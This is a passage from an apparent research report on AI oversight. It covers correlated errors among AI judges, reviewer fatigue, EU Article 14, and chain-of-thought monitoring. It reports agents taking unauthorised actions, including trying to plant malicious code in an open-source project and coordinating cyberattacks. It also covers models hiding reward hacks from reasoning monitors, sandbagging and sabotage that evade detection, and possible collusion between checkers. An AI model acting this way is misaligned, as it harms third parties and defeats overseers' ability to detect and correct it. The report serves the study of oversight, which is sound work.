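Better models solve some of the problems that other models get wrong. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) identified 141 situations in which 14 fast decision systems all read the facts correctly and still chose the wrong action. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, got 40% of those right, compared with 88% overall. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that one well-known bias in language-model judges, preferring an answer because of where it appears in a list, had almost disappeared by 2026. All five of the 2026 judges it studied still had a bias related to the length of answers.

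Agreement is more informative when questions have definite answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models were unanimous and wrong on only about 2% of 198 hard science questions. On one of these, all four gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models it studied failed on the same 5% or so of problems in one maths test. But for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was right, though an overseer would still need some way to tell which one.

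More correlation between models' mistakes does not necessarily mean more danger, because accuracy has been rising too. In a hypothetical example, two older models each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, and two newer models each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6. The newer pair lets through 3.1% of errors, compared with 7.2% for the older pair, mainly because each model is more accurate. But the second newer model is a weaker check on the first, catching only 38% of the errors it misses, compared with 64% for the older pair.

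Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 models with downloadable weights. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' internal signals. That share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure specific pairs than to choose them by maker.

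Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer one way to choose models that are less likely to make the same mistakes. They gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and used file compression to measure how alike the replies were, since two texts with shared patterns compress better together than apart. Models that wrote alike also tended to make the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen using this measure got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and Tieman and Markou think this is partly because current models offer little diversity to choose from.

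A developer can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true statement, so the check exposes the error. In the other 4, they reject the true statement, and the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. Training a model to be consistent therefore first removes the errors that this check can detect.

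### Related models and lenient judges

Two models can share more than training data. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a risk of this practice called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. The new model can pick up the old one's preferences, or even harmful tendencies, from data that developers have filtered to remove every apparent trace of them. So a monitor trained on an agent's outputs could acquire the tendency it should detect. However, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers have not observed the effect when the two models started from different base models (the general-purpose models that developers then train further).

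Such relationships can be hard to see from outside. Perplexity's Decider, the second judge that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, started from a Qwen model, and its published training code uses a GPT-5.6 model from OpenAI to label some of the data. Their comparison also included another GPT-5.6 model as a judge. A customer who bought one checker from Perplexity and another from OpenAI could easily assume they were unrelated.

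These ties also affect the scores that AI judges give. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favour models trained on text from models related to the judge. In one test, the bias averaged 19.3% when the training text came from a model descended from the judge, 8.9% when it came from a different model in the same series, and 2.8% when it came from a model in the same family but a different series. Judges do not always favour related models. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges preferred their own answers, but two gave lower scores to models of their own general type. Some of a judge's preference for its own answers may also be justified, if those answers are better.

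Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge their own actions more leniently by keeping the action the same and changing only how it was presented. A model rated the action either in a fresh conversation, as something a user had submitted, or after it had appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work. All ten models tested were more lenient toward their own work in at least some settings. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files when the change was presented as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak was its own.

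Merely telling the model "you wrote this" had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Starting a new conversation did help and takes almost no effort, but it removes only this leniency. The model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, wants AI agents to be overseen by a system whose training rewards something different from theirs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would form hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would have no goals of its own. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, compared it to a weather model, which predicts whether it will rain but has no preference either way.

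As a guardrail, the system would check an agent's actions before they happen. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and software blocks it if the estimate is above a set threshold. An ordinary language model could do the same job, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems trained to imitate people and achieve outcomes can acquire goals that nobody intended. A monitor with goals might have a reason to let a dangerous action pass. (LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025 to build the system.)

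The predictor would also treat its training text differently from a language model. A language model that has read many claims that the Earth is flat may repeat them when a question invites it. The predictor would treat each claim as something a person said and look for the best explanation of why they said it, which here is that they were mistaken. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that honesty is the route to safety and that training for it requires changing only the training objective.

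One objection is that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. A program could ask it which action would most probably achieve some goal, take that action and ask again. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that Bengio and colleagues concede this, and that their guarantee covers only the predictor by itself. Keeping the predictor by itself depends on the people who run it. Bengio has since said that he put too much stress on the system being "non-agentic", and accepted that the approach is more compatible with agency than people had thought. This makes the proposal more practical, but it also means that the predictor's lack of goals can't guarantee the safety of whatever people build around it.

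Other critics doubt that a very capable predictor would remain without goals. It would presumably form hypotheses about itself, and its answers change what people do, so it might start choosing answers for their effects. The proposal is to prevent this by training the predictor towards a fixed objective that does not depend on what happens after it answers. It could also be limited to hypothetical questions. The 2026 paper behind LawZero's announcement, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develops this into a formal argument. Its abstract, on Bengio's website, claims that such a system can predict agents and their actions without choosing its outputs to achieve anything.

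Even without goals, the predictor would learn from the human record, as agents do, and might miss a danger that nobody has written about. The best answer is to consider several hypotheses and act cautiously when they disagree. Suppose the evidence gives 95% of the weight to a hypothesis under which the chance of harm is 0.01%, and 5% to one under which it is 20%. The weighted average is about 1%, but a cautious guardrail would act on the 20%. As a result, it would also block many harmless actions, and it could still miss a danger that none of its hypotheses includes.

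Setting the threshold is also hard. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of harm, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions just below the limit has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. A guardrail for long tasks would have to track the total risk of the actions it has already allowed.

LawZero's main result of 2026 is a mathematical safety case, published in July, that sets out requirements for a concrete design. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero had started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and that researchers were still building the system. The argument for a predictor without goals is therefore much more developed than the evidence that one works as a guardrail.

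### Many narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of one agent pursuing its own aims. He proposed that developers instead build many systems that each do a limited job, and use some of them to check others. This approach does not require anyone to build a single trustworthy overseer. One system might draft a plan while several more look for flaws in it, each without knowing what the other reviewers have reported.

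AI systems that are meant to check one another might collude by covering up one another's dangerous actions. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a restatement of the argument, Drexler asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligent system. The answer depends on how many systems there are and how much they differ. Suppose each of twenty checkers has a 20% chance of exposing a harmful plan. If they act independently, the chance that all twenty stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are copies that always act alike, that chance is 80%.

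Critics reply that very capable systems would find ways to cooperate at people's expense. They accept that a group of twenty systems could include one that would expose the rest, but say the builders would need good reason to think their own group did. Even some people who find Drexler's argument convincing think it requires careful design and many systems. They would expect two very capable systems to collude if they were simply left to play against each other.

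Recent events give the worry some support. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents in 2026 that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. Tieman and Markou mention one such attack, in which hundreds of agents took part and few refused, to show that near-identical agents can all fail in the same way. That attack is a poor test of Drexler's proposal, which calls for systems that differ. But the proposal would be hard to carry out with today's models if nine judges from seven makers are worth only about two independent votes. Such judges could let a dangerous plan through without conspiring, if they all overlooked the same flaw.

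## Can people keep watch over fast and busy AI systems?

People do not learn from the same training data as AI models, so a human reviewer might catch what a second model would miss. But people get tired and bored, and they lose skills they do not use. Psychologists studied these problems in chemical plants and cockpits long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder.

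Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time to do so in an emergency.

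Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

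Her remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training has to teach general strategies. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to correct. For failures that leave only seconds to react, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

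### The arithmetic of approval

AI agents can also make more requests than people can review carefully. Many coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command, and a busy session can produce hundreds of requests. At ten seconds each, reviewing 1,000 requests takes about 2.8 hours, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read a long command. At that rate, a company whose agents make 100,000 requests would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

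An alarm that picks out suspicious requests saves most of that time. But harmful requests are rare, so most alarms are false. If a share r of requests is harmful, and the alarm catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the alarm catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Checking only the flagged requests cuts the reviewer's work from 278 hours to three, but only about 8% of those requests are harmful. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only to 9%, whereas wrongly flagging one in 1,000 harmless requests, instead of one in 100, would raise it to 47%.

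According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automated check in its coding agent, Claude Code, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. At the published rates, if one action in 1,000 were harmful, about 17% of the check's alarms would be right, and if one in 10,000 were, only 2% would be. Most of these alarms don't reach the user, because the agent responds to a block by looking for a safer way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

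Reviewers also get worse as they receive more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second gives the reviewer far more chances to intervene but can still be less safe, because each request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention and encourages a habit of approving. On this view, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions that look risky.

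### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier figures. These rates alone show little about how well people review requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. Measuring review quality requires testing people with requests that are known to be dangerous.

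Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though approval did not run the command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

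Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone let through 116 dangerous commands. If a command had needed approval from both the check and the tester, 110 would still have got through. Testers caught only 5% of what the check missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so they did worst on the commands where a second safeguard would have been most useful.

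Anthropic used this study to justify replacing permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at risk, and developers may take more care with their own code. Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen between manual approval and the automated check themselves, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

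Many users had stopped reviewing agents' requests. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

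People might oversee AI agents better if approval requests gave them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most products show the user only a one-line command, which gives them less to judge than a preview of the change or an outline of the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns developers not to mistake repeated approval for growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to get on with the work.

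Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often and describe what the agent intends to do, which users are well placed to judge. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, so the figure is better evidence that people read plans than that they spot hazards in them. Experienced users seem to change how they supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

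### When human review helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together on many other tasks. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23.

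When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. In nearly all the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

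This is awkward for oversight because companies often adopt AI for tasks it does better than their staff. But the experiments measured average performance, and oversight is often meant to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who prevents one fatal error may be well worth employing, even if they lower average accuracy by wrongly overruling the AI on ten small matters.

The same researchers have since studied generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People and AI working together beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The improvement over people alone was larger where the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found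 no significant effect. These are correlations, so something else about those experiments may explain them. AI agents also searched for and read the papers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

People can also bring their own biases to the review. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those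 with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Automation bias doesn't explain this well. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. Participants overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, while the generic AI still shifted their choices towards its recommendations. People can therefore overrule an AI often without correcting its bias.

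Human review seems to help most when the reviewer is better than the AI at the task or knows something it does not. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. Reviewers also appear to do better when they receive fewer requests and those requests describe the consequences. The professionals in the Commission's study also wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. But feedback may not be enough. In an experiment described in the magazine, people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

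### A reviewer who refused

In July 2026, one person's judgement stopped an AI agent from causing potentially serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge. To measure what the models could do, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

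In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and persuade the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the agents' behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had built a live monitor for this evaluation, and the alert came from general security monitoring. The person who blocked the worst action worked outside the Institute and had no part in its safety plan.

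The maintainer's position was probably easier than that of Anthropic's testers. Maintainers know their projects, expect some proposed changes to be bad, and can take their time, because no change goes in until they accept it. Still, AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier", and that a more capable agent might get past it. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen and tighter controls on internet access. It also cautions that the test conditions were unusual. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

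### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The duty is in Article 14, which has five paragraphs. In the consolidated text of July 2026, European Commission's *Article 14*, they require the following:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
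| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and under foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds the measures in, specifies them for the organisation using the system, or does both |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults |
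| 4(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 4(e) | They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state |
| 5 | At least two competent people must separately verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them |

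Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, which is why Langer and colleagues wanted tests of overseers' performance. The experiments also cast doubt on some of the paragraph's assumptions. Participants in the Commission's study knew that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them, so the awareness that 4(b) requires may not change what people do. Participants with the fair AI could override it, as 4(d) requires, and did so partly to favour the applicants they already preferred.

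The two-person rule in paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the software selects people who look alike, and its false matches tend to be hard for both reviewers to spot. The article has no rule on whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer, which would make their mistakes even more alike. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty, but the rule does not apply in these areas where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

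Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I). In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a related duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

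### Who checks the overseers?

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what most of the policies expect of them. In his view, relying on an ineffective check makes a flawed system look acceptable, gives the public a false sense of security, and lets vendors and officials blame the employee who approved the decision. Manheim and Homewood similarly object that having people approve what a computer has already decided gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight".

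Green would require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This requirement for evidence would have exposed the problem in Anthropic's study, because testing the reviewers would have shown that they missed most dangerous commands.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, starts from the same evidence about human error but focuses more on making oversight work. In a 2023 article on the AI Act, he proposes "institutionalised distrust", or designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies already treat officials this way, through limited terms, collective decisions, published reasons and judicial review. AI overseers would likewise have to justify their decisions, and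 other people would check them.

A second layer of people would have as much to review as the first if it had to check everything again. It could instead test the reviewers with planted errors, much as Anthropic's vendor did. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Planted errors have drawbacks, however. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers who expect tests may also dismiss a real danger as another test. Laux's approach would overcome Green's objection only if a poor result could lead the agency to withdraw the system, as well as to retrain the reviewers.

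## Can an AI system be built so that people can see why it acts?

A reviewer who sees only the command "python3 setup.py" has little information for judging it. They could judge it better if they knew what the agent was trying to do, or worry about it less if the system could not cause certain kinds of damage. Developers can have a model write out its reasoning, build a model whose internal parts people can follow, or prove mathematically that a system stays within stated limits. Of these, only written reasoning is widely used on the most capable models, and during 2026 it became weaker evidence of why a model acts.

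### Why written reasoning can reveal intentions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and later layers build on the results of earlier ones. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all advanced models, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. If each layer could do one step of a calculation, a model with 100 layers could do 100 steps before writing anything, so a calculation of 1,000 steps would have to go through the text at least nine times.

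*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this property. Its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI. The paper distinguishes reasoning that a model must write down to succeed at a task from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. A monitor can rely more on the necessary reasoning, because the model can't do the task without writing it down, whereas the next round of training could remove a mere tendency.

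Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training doesn't push the model to make its reasoning look respectable. The reasoning can therefore include things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before misbehaving, and one that explained it was transferring money because it was following instructions on a website.

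A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. The model might write down only the harmless part and do the rest inside its layers, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a database with one command, need hardly any reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch some misbehaviour, but reasoning that looks harmless is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

The paper calls this opportunity "fragile" because ordinary decisions by developers could end it. If developers train much more heavily on problems with checkable answers, the models' reasoning might drift away from readable English. If they grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite, models might learn to write whatever graders like. New designs might let models do long reasoning without writing it out. Even showing the reasoning to users could backfire, since a company embarrassed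 by it would be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe. The paper accepts, however, that a developer might reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

### Testing the reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all of them:

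| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Remove or alter parts of the reasoning, and see whether the answers get worse as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, and see whether performance drops |

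A model can pass one of these tests because it fails another. If its answer is already fixed, rewording the justification won't affect its performance, so the model passes the rewording test.

Models also justify answers after the fact when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), researchers asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, without mentioning any leaning towards "yes". Rates of such rationalisation ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

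One can also ask whether a model's account of itself helps anyone predict what it will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts how the first model will answer altered versions of the question. It then does so again with the first model's explanation in front of it. The measure is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

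In a hypothetical example, if the second model predicts correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is eight percentage points. An explanation that merely sounds good does not improve accuracy. The real explanations did improve the model's predictions.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. This result is encouraging for larger models, but it concerns explanations of an answer, which may differ from the reasoning a model writes before reaching one.

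*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two things that a monitor needs: legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in it. Any capable language model can do the scoring, so the method is easy to apply. However, it does not measure faithfulness, so a fluent and complete justification that a model invented after reaching its answer might score well on both.

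### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published that October, describes a case where training put pressure on a model's reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way of getting a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that prints the answers the tests expect without calculating anything.

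Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, which alone would have suggested that the penalty was working. But features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

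Google reported shares, so the number of silent shortcuts depends on how many there were in total. If that total rose by the same 26%, then every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it took silently | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these figures, the number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by a tenth. The word count fell much faster than the number of mentioned shortcuts. The model may have written less about each shortcut it still mentioned, or stopped discussing ones it had considered but not taken.

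A model penalized for shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning could reduce the penalty either by doing the task properly or by no longer mentioning the shortcuts. A grader that finds shortcuts only by reading the reasoning can't distinguish the two, so training rewards both. The number of shortcuts it finds can fall even while the model takes more of them, if the share mentioned falls faster than the number taken rises. To tell whether the model is taking fewer shortcuts or mentioning fewer, a developer needs evidence that the penalty has not affected. For example, tests that the model has never seen would catch a program that only prints expected answers, whatever the reasoning contained.

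Google also did a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model, but Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them. The researchers saw this when they added a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty did not specifically target the reasoning, but it may have led the models to avoid talking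 openly about cheating because the original model rarely did so.

### Weaker evidence from newer models

Released models have also become harder to monitor. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the decline held at most output lengths. According to Forkast, Astra could also control what it wrote in its reasoning much better than Sol, scoring 60.9% on a measure of this ability compared with Sol's 16.1%. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes, and most of its evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to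 evade monitoring.

The same overview describes Astra as better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Google's training run is a reason for caution about that figure, because if a monitor relies partly on written reasoning, a model that writes down less incriminating information will draw fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Astra also did better on separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

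Davies and Bearman found similar warnings from the other leading developers. Google said Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models, but its audits also found less unfaithful reasoning in more powerful models. The developers use different tests, so an outsider can't tell whose models have declined most in monitorability.

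Some changes go unnoticed because nobody has a test for them yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any later model tested by October 2026. The test for this did not exist when the model was released. A model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so, but developers need to know that it can before they rely on a monitor.

A design change could do more lasting damage than a training error. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", which runs its computation through the same layers several times before producing each token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. In the earlier illustration, a model that ran its 100 layers five times could do 500 steps before writing anything, so a 1,000-step calculation would have to pass through the text only once. Much more of the reasoning could stay hidden,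 even on hard tasks.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Developers may be able to repair some of this damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had models write several pieces of reasoning for the same question, each followed by an answer. They then rewarded reasoning that made its own answer more predictable than the other pieces did. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

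log P(answer given its own reasoning) − log(average P(answer given each piece of reasoning))

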